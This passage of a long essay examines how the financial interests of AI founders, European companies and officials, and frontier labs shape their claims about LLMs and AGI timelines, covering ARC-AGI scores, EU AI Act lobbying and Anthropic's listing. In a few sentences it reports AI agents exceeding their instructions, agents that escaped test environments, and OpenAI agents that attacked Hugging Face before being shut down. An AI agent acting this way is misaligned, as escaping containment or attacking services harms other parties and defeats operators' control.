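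A founder can't hedge in the same way. LeCun could not easily ask scientists to leave their jobs, or investors to wait many years for a product, while giving his method a 5% chance of working. Founders are also self-selected, because researchers who give an idea a 5% chance usually keep their jobs and those who are sure of it start companies. According to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Louis Castricato came to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying LLMs and went on to start Overworld, which builds interactive video game worlds. Founders' views can therefore be unrepresentative of researchers' views even if each founder is sincere.

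LeCun also makes a financial argument against his competitors. TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026) reports him telling CNBC that investors were paying for most people's use of AI. He said OpenAI and Anthropic would have to raise prices or cut costs, or there would be "a big bubble explosion". His prediction could be right even if LLMs were months from AGI, since a company can run out of money before it finishes its work. He would gain if investors moved money from LLMs to world models, but a crash would probably make it harder for any AI startup to raise money, including his own. AMI Labs has already raised $1.03 billion, so it could go longer than most without raising more.

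### What the sale of World Labs changes

Fei-Fei Li makes a weaker claim than LeCun does. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, quotes her as saying that World Labs began from the belief that "language alone isn't sufficient for model development". Someone who expects AGI in 2028 from models trained on text, images, video and computer use could agree with her.

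Fei-Fei Li's financial interest changed when AMD bought her company, World Labs. Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) reports that AMD issued 14,978,322 shares to World Labs' owners on 13 November, worth about $8.0 billion at that day's price. Before the sale, Li gained if investors doubted LLMs, but she is now chief scientist at AMD, which supplies the companies that build them. AMD has agreed to provide OpenAI with chips that draw six gigawatts of power, about as much as several large power stations produce. It has also agreed to supply Anthropic and to invest up to $5 billion in that company. If investors lost faith in LLMs, AMD's shares would probably fall, and so would the value of what World Labs' owners received.

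A listener can use this to test whether her views follow her interests. If she keeps saying that language is not enough, the belief looks independent of her old company's need for money. If she stops, that would be weaker evidence that her views follow her interests, because executives also avoid criticising their customers.

AMD's motives are weak evidence about whether LLMs have reached a limit. It had already invested in World Labs twice, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*, and the two companies had been adapting World Labs' models to AMD's chips. AMD wants to know what kinds of models its future chips will have to run. It also plans to use Claude, an LLM, widely in its engineering.

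### "LLMs cannot" and "AGI is far off"

The founders of these companies do not generally say that AGI is far off. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that current methods would make some further progress and then stall. Asked how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a human and then surpasses humans, he said five to twenty years. In 2025 Chollet said that he had shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, or roughly 2030. That forecast counts as near-term by the usual five-year standard, although he still thought that LLMs needed something added.

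LeCun is vaguer and more cautious. In October 2024 he wrote on X that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and could take much longer. He noted that Altman had just predicted superintelligence in "a few thousand days", which is at least six years or so, and concluded that they did not disagree. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun gives no date. He says he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, but that this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs.

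These dates are about where a founder's interest would put them, since the founder benefits from saying that AGI is several years away and won't come from LLMs. Investors who doubt LLMs will still not fund another method unless they think it can succeed while they own their shares. To return 15% a year, an investment held for 30 years has to grow 66-fold, and venture funds normally have to repay their own investors within about ten years. A forecast of 2060 would hurt a founder almost as much as a forecast that LLMs will reach AGI next year.

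The founders may be sincere even though their forecasts match their financial interests, since a researcher with no shares who thinks one or two ideas are missing might give the same dates. But those interests are a reason to discount the founders' optimism about their own approach as well as their skepticism about language models. People who quote LeCun as an authority against near-term AGI often omit that he is also selling what he considers a faster route to it.

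LeCun's criticism of LLMs depends on what he counts as one. He tells Manyika that a "pure LLM" cannot search for a solution, and that systems that do search, by generating many possible answers and using a second network to choose the best, are no longer pure LLMs. Today's leading products do much more than predict text, since their developers train them by trial and error, let them run code, and have them work through long chains of reasoning. If one of these products reached human-level intelligence, LeCun could say that his claim about pure LLMs still held. AMI Labs would still be in trouble, because its investors are betting against competitors' products, whatever those products are called. A listener could ask LeCun which future systems he would count as LLMs, and what one would have to do to change his mind.

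### Chollet as critic and benchmark-maker

In a June 2024 podcast interview, François Chollet said OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years. He argued that it had led the leading labs to stop publishing their research, and that excitement about LLMs had drawn money and talent away from other ideas. Afifi-Sabet stresses the second reason. Chollet worked for Google at the time, so he was criticising a competitor, but Google was also building LLMs and had little to gain from the claim that they were a distraction. He had a much clearer commercial interest in that claim after he announced Ndea in January 2025.

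Chollet's charge that OpenAI delayed AGI by five to ten years doesn't fit well with his later forecast that AGI will arrive in about 2030. Together they imply that without OpenAI, AGI would have arrived between 2020 and 2025. Few researchers would accept that, and Chollet probably wouldn't either. The charge makes more sense as a complaint about where the field's money went than as an estimate of the delay.

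Chollet's benchmarks are more useful than his charge because they let other people check his claims. He published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Ordinary people find most of the puzzles easy. Chollet wanted to measure a system's ability to learn something unfamiliar, which he thinks LLMs lack.

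When Chollet made his charge, general-purpose LLMs without special help solved only a small percentage of the puzzles. That December, OpenAI's o3, which generates long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored about 76%, or 88% with far more computing. Chollet called this an important advance but said o3 was not AGI. In the ARC Prize Foundation's results for 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents a puzzle.

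Chollet's team had meanwhile built harder versions. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games.

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
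| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's context-management features | 99.9% |

The two September figures come from the same day and differ only in the harness, the software that feeds observations to a model and manages its memory. The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models. Even using that figure, the best score rose more than a hundredfold in six months. Afifi-Sabet's remark that no LLM has come close to succeeding on the benchmark is therefore out of date.

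First scores on ARC-AGI are always low, because Chollet's team chooses tasks that people find easy and current AI finds hard. A score of 0.5% in March was evidence that such tasks still existed, but it was little evidence of how long they would stay hard for AI. The later scores count against the view that LLM-based systems cannot adapt to unfamiliar problems. Chollet can reply that the winning systems combine an LLM with search and other components, much as he had recommended. That would support his view of what LLMs lacked, but it would also mean that the large LLM companies found it without Ndea.

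The ARC Prize Foundation also has an interest in the result. Its benchmarks attract attention while machines fail them, so its staff might be slow to declare that a test has settled anything. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, but on the day the model came out it published scores that undercut its co-founder's earlier position. Few other critics of LLMs have built a test that could prove them wrong and then reported the results so promptly. Readers have some reason to doubt Chollet's judgement about what the tests mean, but very little reason to doubt the scores.

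### The academic version

In May 2026 LeCun advised universities not to work on LLMs because they cannot afford the computing. Training a $100 million model would use up a hundred $1 million grants, and a professor who trained a much smaller model might learn nothing the companies did not already know. The advice is sensible even for someone who expects LLMs to reach AGI in 2028, because it concerns where a professor's work can make a difference. People who quote it as evidence against LLMs are treating it as a forecast.

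The advice is convenient for AMI Labs, which says it wants to build AI with the academic community. If more universities worked on world models, the company could use their published results and hire their graduates. But the advice did not originate with AMI Labs, since LeCun told students much the same thing in 2024, while he was still at Meta. The reasoning is also incomplete, because academics can study LLMs without training one, by testing models through their public interfaces or examining open-weight models. Some of the most useful criticism of LLMs comes from such work.

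Professors have interests of their own in the debate, even if they own no shares:

- Grants. LeCun tells Manyika that academics must pay for their students and postdocs, usually with money from a programme that a funding agency considers important, so a critic of LLMs may need the agency to share her doubts.
- Readers. Journalists looking for balance often call the same few critics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has written books and a widely read newsletter criticising deep learning, would probably lose part of his audience if he decided that LLMs were enough. His doubts about neural networks are decades older than the newsletter.
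- Reputation. Scientists give great credit to someone who turns out to be right when most of the field was wrong. LeCun knows this from experience, since he, Hinton and Bengio worked on neural networks when they were out of fashion and later shared the Turing Award for it.

Most of the money, however, is in LLMs. A computer scientist who praises them can more easily find a well-paid job at a frontier lab, free computing or a company to sponsor her students, and one who calls them a dead end may lose all three. Criticising LLMs may therefore go against the interests of a young researcher without tenure, but it probably doesn't for a famous professor with a company, a newsletter or a long record of criticising them.

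## European companies and governments competing with US labs

Mistral, the Paris company that makes Europe's best-known LLMs, builds the same kind of system as OpenAI and Anthropic with far less money and far fewer chips. By March 2025 it had raised $1 billion, while OpenAI had raised $18 billion (Goldman, 2025, *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*). OpenAI could turn to Microsoft for computing power, and Anthropic to Google and Amazon, but no technology giant had guaranteed Mistral a supply of chips.

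Europe as a whole is about as far behind. Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* gives Europe's share of the world's AI computing, and Money.bg's *Europe 2031* compares the largest sites and gives the size of a single OpenAI funding round. According to ABC Color, Mistral had just raised €3 billion when its co-founder and chief executive, Arthur Mensch, spoke to French radio in October 2026.

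| Measure | Europe | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised by March 2025 | Mistral, $1 billion | OpenAI, $18 billion | 18 |
| One later fundraising | Mistral, €3 billion | OpenAI, $122 billion | About 35 |
| Share of world AI computing | 5% | 80% | 16 |
| Power of the largest AI supercomputing site | 83 megawatts | 1,250 megawatts | 15 |

### What Mistral needs its audiences to believe

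Mistral sells mainly to businesses, including the insurer Axa and the food company Mars. Mensch told Goldman that European companies wanted an AI partner "independent of geopolitical tensions". Their worry became concrete in June 2026, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop serving its Fable model to customers outside the US. Anthropic later restored access, but Mensch complained that nobody had asked Europeans for their opinion, as ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* reports.

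Mistral gains commercially if people think that AGI is a myth and that smaller models with good applications are enough. A customer who expects AGI within three years may hesitate to build on the models of a company that is behind. A customer who thinks AGI is a myth can compare Mistral and OpenAI like any other software vendors, and might accept a slightly weaker product in return for more control.

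But Mistral also needs billions for computing. Investors and governments have little reason to provide the money if smaller models are enough, so Mistral's fundraising benefits if they think frontier models are vital. The two messages undermine each other, because a customer who thinks frontier models are vital may buy one from OpenAI, and a finance minister who thinks applications are enough may leave model training to the Americans.

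Mensch could avoid the conflict by saying that AI matters enormously to the economy, that it is still ordinary software under human control, and that Mistral is close enough to the leaders to catch up. This message would alarm none of his audiences and would give each of them a reason to support the company. Most of what he said in 2026 fits it. But someone with no shares in Mistral could hold the same opinions, so a listener has to check each one separately.

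### Lobbying over the EU AI Act

In 2023, EU negotiators were deciding whether the AI Act should regulate general-purpose models themselves or only the products that companies build with them. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, wanted it to regulate only the products. He compared a general-purpose model to a programming language, which people can use for good or bad. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became an adviser to Mistral, also pressed for lighter rules. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for developers of general-purpose models instead of detailed legal requirements. In December, the negotiators compromised on transparency duties for all such models and heavier duties for those that pose systemic risk.

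Mensch's comparison of models to programming languages works best if models stay fairly weak. A model that can plan an attack gives a criminal skill they lack, which a programming language does not. Someone who expected AGI soon would have had trouble defending the comparison, so doubts about near-term AGI helped Mistral's legal argument as well as its sales.

Rules for products alone, however, would have spared OpenAI and Google the same duties as Mistral, so the position was not designed to hurt larger competitors. A company that wanted only to handicap its rivals would have asked for strict rules on the largest models, which it could not afford to train.

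In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in the company. This angered some members of the European Parliament, who had heard that softer rules would protect an independent European champion. In July 2025, Mensch signed an open letter asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act, but that same month Mistral agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign.

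### What Mensch denies about AGI

In April 2024, Mensch told the New York Times that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" (Hogg 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*). He said he was a strong atheist and so did not believe in AGI.

This argument is against a god-like machine and doesn't address definitions of AGI based on ordinary work, such as OpenAI's. Mensch sounded far less skeptical about work. He told the newspaper that workers would have to retrain more quickly than in earlier technological revolutions, "not in 10 years but more like in two". In October 2026 he told the radio station France Inter that jobs in services, and increasingly in industry, would change quite deeply within five years.

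Hogg notes that Mensch also called for light regulation in Europe, which might partly explain why he dismissed the more worrying possibilities. The timing weakens this explanation a little, since the European Parliament had already passed the AI Act in March 2024. But officials still had to write the detailed guidance for general-purpose models, and Mistral still had to persuade customers that it could compete with OpenAI. If Mensch had believed AGI was close, he would also have had to explain why he had founded a company so far behind in the race to build it.

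By 2026 he was talking more about the dangers of AI than about AGI. At a summit in New Delhi that February, he called the extreme risks that Altman and Amodei described "still science fiction" and the warnings "mostly distraction tactics". *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, an account of his interview with Le Monde and France Inter, reports that he saw the real near-term risk as massive influence on how people think and vote. He feared an "information oligopoly" of assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok.

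That choice of risks suits Mistral. Extreme risks would justify rules that Mistral has to obey, while an oligopoly of American assistants is a problem that Mistral's own assistant might help solve. He could still be right, since a few assistants that answer most people's political questions would have a great deal of influence whatever happens with AGI. But even if influence is the most pressing risk this year, the extreme risks may be real in five years, and Altman was talking about systems he thought could appear within "a couple of years".

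In October, Mensch told France Inter that AI "remains software" and that operators can disconnect it because it runs on physical machines. He attributed recent cases of agents exceeding their instructions to poor design and supervision. According to ABC Color, he again suggested that large companies have an incentive to stress the risks.

The claim about disconnection is partly right. OpenAI did shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but about a week after the attack, because it first had to find out that the agents were its own. The argument is also awkward for Mistral, because an attacker who downloads one of its open models becomes the operator.

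Being software also doesn't limit what AI can do. Alpoge completed the Riemann proof with Claude, which is software. So "AI remains software" is a claim about control and doesn't imply that AGI is far off.

### The European response to the call for a slowdown

In September 2026, after Amodei urged labs to improve their models more slowly, Mensch said that Mistral had no plans to do so. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports Mensch's interview with CNBC on 29 September, a day after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. Mensch called the American debate over safety "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He thought companies needed better systems to contain agents, and added that Mistral provides monitoring to its customers.

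In making the charge of negligence, Mensch conceded more than he had in February. A system that can be contained only through careful monitoring might do harm without it, and he acknowledged that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect". So he and Amodei agree that agents can misbehave, but they disagree about whether better engineering is enough or developers must also slow down.

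Mensch's answer does not follow directly from Mistral's competitive position. If Mistral is a year behind and keeps working while the leaders stop for six months, it will be only six months behind when they resume. A chief executive who cared only about catching up would have had reason to praise the leaders for slowing down and say that his own company was too small to need to. Mensch gave up that advantage by treating the whole debate as a cover for negligence.

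He had commercial reasons for doing so. Mistral was raising money to train bigger models, and investors would hesitate to fund computing power that the company might have to leave idle. He also told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large", a claim that would make it hard for Mistral to seek an exemption from a slowdown meant for developers near the frontier. In *Es gibt kein Doom-Szenario*, a German interview from the same autumn, Muth describes him as rejecting any doom scenario and regarding his US competitors' drastic warnings as a trick, while insisting that Europe must not miss the race.

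European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, by contrast, said in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September that self-improving models were becoming more dangerous, and mentioned agents that had escaped their test environments. Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026) quotes her promise to invite the leading labs to Brussels and "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), she also promised to work with Canada, the UK and other partners on evaluating and verifying models. She thereby accepted part of Amodei's proposal, but the meeting and partnerships she announced would not oblige any lab to slow down.

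Von der Leyen's position is convenient for Europe, which has few frontier developers. A slowdown would do it little harm and might give its companies time to catch up. Verification would also give the EU a larger role in the world, and she said that the AI Act puts it in a position to help shape global efforts. Europe's lag doesn't explain why she and Mensch disagreed about the slowdown. Their roles predict their answers better, since her institution regulates AI and his company has to attract capital.

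### Mensch's case for frontier models

While Mensch was calling the extreme risks science fiction, he was also telling European governments that they needed the most advanced models. In a column in Le Monde, he attacked people who wanted Europe to build applications on other people's open models, calling this a "fundamental error, which will cost Europe its place in the world". He argued that nobody owned the protocols the internet ran on, whereas the owner of a closed model can raise its price, retire it or cut off access.

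He made the argument more urgently at the German government's digital summit in Berlin on 2 November. He said governments were increasingly treating AI as a weapon of war, so the US and China might stop exporting their next models to Europe. onvista's *KI als Kriegswaffe?* (2026) reports that he considered it absolutely critical for Europe to have its own factory for reasoning models and world models. He compared the effort to building civil nuclear power. In an interview at the summit, which DC News relays from Politico, he called it a trap to focus on industrial AI and leave the underlying models to others.

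He said "AI remains software" and made the comparison with weapons less than four weeks apart. Both statements can be true, because software that people fully control can still be a weapon, and an export ban depends on what officials in Washington believe. But he chose the reassuring description when discussing loss of control and the alarming one when asking for investment. Either statement alone is a poor guide to how powerful he thinks AI will become.

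The US government had already cut off Fable, so Mensch's warning about access doesn't rest on his word alone. But Europe has an alternative to both Mistral and closed foreign models as long as Chinese developers publish strong open ones, which nobody can recall after a company has downloaded them. Mensch's argument holds only if Chinese developers stop publishing these models or the gap between open and closed models grows.

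The same open models are Mistral's most immediate commercial problem. DC News reports that the German search engine Ecosia stopped using Mistral's models because they did not meet its needs. Ecosia's chief executive said that switching to Chinese models had halved its costs and improved overall performance. When Politico asked whether companies would accept worse prices or performance for the sake of sovereignty, Mensch replied that there was no trade-off between competitiveness, quality and sovereignty. Ecosia's decision suggests that at least one customer did face that trade-off. If many others do, Mistral will depend more on governments willing to pay for independence.

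Mensch told France Inter that Mistral had trained its new model, Large 4, with a fraction of the computing that some competitors used, and that it still beat some leading Chinese models on certain tests. If independent testers confirm this, it is evidence of efficiency, but efficiency may not close the gap with US labs. Suppose a US lab has 16 times as much computing as Mistral, and Mistral finds a method that gets four times as much out of each chip. The US lab's effective advantage falls to a factor of four, then returns to 16 once it adopts the method. Mistral makes its methods easier to adopt by publishing weights and, as Mensch told Goldman, "a lot of findings around how we built it".

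### Governments that decide what to fund

European governments that cannot afford to compete in training frontier models also have an incentive to believe that they do not need to. In her September speech, von der Leyen said that Europe could gain the most from AI without developing the frontier technology. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when the Commission had described European AI as essential to the continent's independence.

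She was not skeptical about AGI, though. In May 2025 she had told a conference on the EU budget that when officials negotiated the existing budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that they now expected it the following year. That November, dozens of scientists asked her in an open letter to retract the claim, objecting that it rested on marketing statements by the heads of US AI companies, including Amodei and Altman, who were driven by profit and ideology.

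The scientists' objection was partly fair. Von der Leyen had given her audience no argument to check, so her claim was only as reliable as the word of the people behind it, who were raising money. But their financial interest did not show that the claim was false. "Approach human reasoning" is also too vague to test, since the Riemann proof could count in its favour and the elementary mistakes that Hassabis listed could count against it.

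In September 2026 she again relied on industry leaders, this time for a different conclusion. She told the Parliament that chief executives were saying it was time to slow down, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too". A company's warning about its own product is better evidence than a boast, but it still comes from people who would help write the rules.

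Two months later, von der Leyen's emphasis had changed again. EU leaders held their first summit discussion devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November. She said Europe would need at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, including advanced AI models, chips and computing, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the EU was mobilising around €30 billion of that for seven "AI gigafactories". That is 6% of the total, or a little over €4 billion per site.

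Mensch took part in the discussion of competitiveness in Dublin, and Hinton in the discussion of AI's effects on society. Mensch told the leaders that Europe had the technology and talent to lead the race and now needed speed, funding and coordination, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron added that Europe should give its companies their first big contracts. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that the preparatory note for the meeting also included the question of how public-sector demand could support a European AI market. The leaders therefore heard from the head of Mistral on whether to spend more on companies like his. They could have learned more by also inviting a European customer that had stopped using Mistral's models.

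Germany announced the most specific plans. Its strategy, presented on the day of the Berlin summit, aims to make the country a "sovereign AI nation" and help establish at least three leading European AI labs by 2030. Notizie.it's *Germania vuole una nazione sovrana dell’IA entro il 2030* (2026) adds that the federal government intends to act as an anchor customer by directing public contracts to European suppliers, and sees cooperation with Mistral as a way to strengthen European alternatives. Mensch welcomed the ambition but said that AI needed a European strategy instead of a national one.

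The money so far is much smaller than the aim. Večernji list's *Europa više ne želi ovisiti o Americi* describes a €125 million contest for new European AI teams, run by Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND. Teams can receive up to €3 million in the first stage, €8 million in the second and €15.5 million in the third, for a total of €26.5 million. That is less than a third of the price of a single $100 million training run. Jano Costard, who runs the agency's contests, says the programme should attract billions in further investment. He also says Europe cannot compete with today's Anthropic and must find new paradigms with abilities that current methods cannot develop. Like the founders of world-model startups, he needs his backers to think current methods have limits.

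Speakers at the Berlin summit tended to recommend what their own organisations had to offer. Tanja Rückert, Bosch's digital chief, said that Europe's opportunity lay in world models trained on factory and vehicle data, which Bosch has in abundance. Robin Rombach, head of the German image-model company Black Forest Labs, stressed visual world models, while Mensch wanted reasoning models first.

Academics with no product to sell can still benefit from funding for their specialities. In taz's *Wo Deutschland mit KI punkten könnte*, Björn Ommer, a professor in Munich, advises against chasing the largest language models and favors physical and industrial AI. He argues that rivals have far more capital and data, and that language models use more resources than other kinds of AI. Readers can check both claims. Ommer also leads the computer vision group where Rombach did his doctoral research, so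 his advice would bring money to his own field.

### *Europe 2031* and its critics

On 11 June 2026, eight people, including an investor, a Google DeepMind researcher and several think-tank staff, published a scenario in which Europe loses its economic and political independence within five years because it reacts too slowly to AI. The next day, Washington cut off access to Anthropic's newest models, which helped make the scenario one of the most discussed papers of the year in Brussels.

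Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) describes European skepticism about AI as comforting but harmful. It says that when the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 came close to the frontier at low cost in early 2025, Europeans concluded that computing power barely mattered, and that when GPT-5 disappointed, they took it as proof of a bubble. Its recommendations do little for Mistral, since it argues that Europe can probably no longer compete in LLMs. It recommends that Europe work with American companies to build tens of gigawatts of computing capacity on European soil in return for guaranteed access to frontier models, and that it invest more in robotics and industrial AI.

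Europe 2031's *About* (2026) concedes that the heads of some large technology companies have made false claims and profit greatly from the AI boom, but holds that their predictions have held up far better than those of European skeptics. It adds, "Just because AI companies say it's sunny doesn't mean it's dark outside." The writers took no money from the AI industry for the project. However, one works at a venture capital firm that could gain from more European spending on AI, and another works at a frontier lab.

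Jo Caudron, a Belgian adviser on technology and geopolitics, drew the opposite lesson from the same gap. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, he argues that Europe should leave the frontier race and start its own, over how widely and how well people use AI. He compares the best models to a Ferrari in Paris, which is of little use to someone running the city's transport, and says previous models are good enough for the vast majority of tasks. He also points out that the scenario's plan contradicts itself, because American companies would remain subject to American law even in European data centres and Washington could still switch the systems off.

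The comparison suits work such as translation, where a better model adds little once the text is right, but it fits cybersecurity poorly, because a defender using last year's model may face an attacker using this year's. Caudron may therefore be right about most tasks but wrong about the few that a country's defence depends on. His view also matches his work, since he advises companies and boards on transformation and would gain if Europe chose to concentrate on adoption.

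Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, makes a more basic objection. The scenario describes in vivid detail what happens if Europe fails to act and AI advances quickly, but ignores the cost of acting if AI does not. Both costs belong in the decision. Suppose that Europe can spend €500 billion now, and that rapid progress in AI would cost an unprepared Europe €5 trillion. If the spending would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when

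chance of rapid progress > €500 billion ÷ €5 trillion = 10%.

If it would prevent only half of the loss, the chance has to exceed 20%. The €5 trillion figure is invented for the example. Data centres would keep some value even if progress were slow, which lowers both thresholds. A government could therefore fund European AI while thinking AGI is probably far off, so its spending is weak evidence of what its officials believe.

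People exaggerate costs as well as benefits to make their case. ITPro reports an estimate by the trade body CCIA Europe that AI sovereignty would cost the EU €115 billion over ten years, about six times the EU's own upper estimate. The trade body's members are mainly American and would lose customers if Europe bought its own systems. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* similarly warns that American industry and officials are using Europe's weakness to argue for dismantling its rules.

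### What competitive position explains

Mensch has a clear reason to dispute the leading labs' warnings because his company is behind, but some people who want the US to keep its lead dispute them too. Constantin quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, telling technology companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has spoken of a coordinated campaign of fearmongering. A European company's need to catch up therefore cannot be the only source of this suspicion.

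Mensch, Costard, Caudron and von der Leyen all started from the fact that Europe has less capital and computing than the US, but they recommended different responses. Mensch recommended catching up, Costard changing the method, Caudron leaving the race, and von der Leyen, in September at least, profiting from other people's models. What each of them sells, funds or governs predicts their recommendations much better than where they live, so being European is a poor reason to discount anyone's opinion.

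None of these recommendations includes a late date for AGI. Mensch's denial of AGI in 2024 comes closest, but he also forecast that work would change within about two years. People who cite him as evidence that AGI is decades away are using his dislike of the term and his opinion that AI is controllable to support a forecast he did not make.

He has the most to gain from his claim that Mistral's next generation of models will close the gap with the US labs "very significantly", because investors, customers and governments all have to believe it before they give him money. It is also the easiest of his claims to check, since anyone can run the same tests on Mistral's models and their American and Chinese competitors.

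## Labs that must raise money and rivals that need not

Mensch has to convince investors that Mistral can catch up with American labs that raise far more money. Critics of those labs think the need to raise it is why their executives say AGI is near. A financial interest can bias a forecast toward an earlier date as easily as a later one, so a listener should examine this charge in the same way as the charges against skeptics.

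### The hype critique in four premises

The critique usually runs like this:

1. Frontier labs spend more than they earn, so they depend on investors.
2. Investors pay more for a lab's shares if they think AGI is close.
3. Executives therefore gain by saying that it is close.
4. Warnings of danger help them too, since people fear a technology only if they think it is powerful.

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at a nonprofit that studies AI risk, made an early version of the argument that optimistic founders attract more funding than cautious ones in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). Her example was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later put hundreds of millions of euros into his Human Brain Project, which never produced the simulation. Taylor also described an organisation that said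 AGI would probably come within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret because they might help someone build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it.

Outsiders still face this problem with the parts of METR's report that Anthropic redacted, although METR's researchers had at least seen them.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, calls AGI a mythology in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. Its complaint is more political than Taylor's. It argues that if people accept that AGI is coming and will cure diseases or fix the climate, objections to monopolies, lost jobs or data centres' electricity use begin to look petty. This could happen even if every executive were sincere and AGI were close, so the argument is a reason to resist the way companies use the idea but does little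 to help estimate when AGI will arrive.

The linguist Emily Bender extends the criticism to the name of the field. Bender (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* that John McCarthy coined the term in a grant proposal for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. She denies that it refers to any coherent set of technologies and traces how people have used it to allocate resources. McCarthy's proposal shows that the term has helped to raise money from the start. But physicists write grant proposals too, so the term's use in fundraising is not evidence about what the machines can do.

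### Do the labs still depend on investors?

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to list its shares, which required it to publish its accounts. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its adjusted operating income was $1.6 billion, compared with a loss of $1.8 billion a year earlier. Adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, such as shares given to employees, so the company may still have made a loss by ordinary accounting.

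Anthropic's sales grew faster than its computing bill in the third quarter. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports revenue of about $16.96 billion for the quarter, 47% more than in the second. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on infrastructure and computing in the first half, about 55% of revenue, and roughly $5 billion in the third quarter, about 29%.

OpenAI's finances are harder to see because it is still a private company. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites an October Reuters report that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Axios had reported in September that annualised revenue was already close to $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed people while OpenAI was seeking investors, so the figures are best treated as part of its sales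 pitch until it publishes audited accounts.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | $50 billion a year in October, or nearly $70 billion a year in September, depending on the source |
| Latest fundraising | More than $107 billion in November, from the listing and private sales of shares | Reportedly seeking money at a value of $1.25 trillion before the new investment |
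| Value | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price | As above, if investors agree |
| Listing | Nasdaq, 19 November 2026 | 2027 at the earliest |

Anthropic no longer spends more than it earns on day-to-day operations, at least on the adjusted figures. But it still raised more than three times its nine-month revenue. A company that raises that much plans to spend far more than it earns, which is enough to support the critique.

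### Do investors pay for AGI?

The Paypers reports that in early October, before Anthropic's listing, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4%, and the valuations under discussion fell to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion.

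METR published its report on Anthropic that same day. Several forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier because of it, but the buyers' estimates fell. Although a falling market may have hidden some of the report's effect, these investors seem to have paid more attention to Anthropic's accounts and market sentiment than to AGI timelines.

They could also have justified $1.5 trillion without expecting AGI. Suppose that a mature software company is worth 25 times its annual profit and keeps 30% of its revenue as profit. It would then need

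$1.5 trillion ÷ 25 ÷ 0.30 = $200 billion

of revenue a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $68 billion a year. If it kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would pass $200 billion after three more quarters. Growth that fast rarely lasts, but an investor could expect Anthropic to need three or four years and still buy the shares, without any opinion about AGI.

Talk of AGI may still be useful to a lab. It probably mattered more when labs had little revenue to show, as when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. It may also help a lab recruit researchers.

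Executives gain when the shares rise. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, so a 1% increase is worth about $1.5 billion to them. WGCU reports that they sold more than 23 million shares in the listing for about $1.9 billion. That was only a little over 1% of their holdings. Founders who keep nearly all their shares gain little from an exaggeration that investors recognize within a year.

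### Replies to the critique

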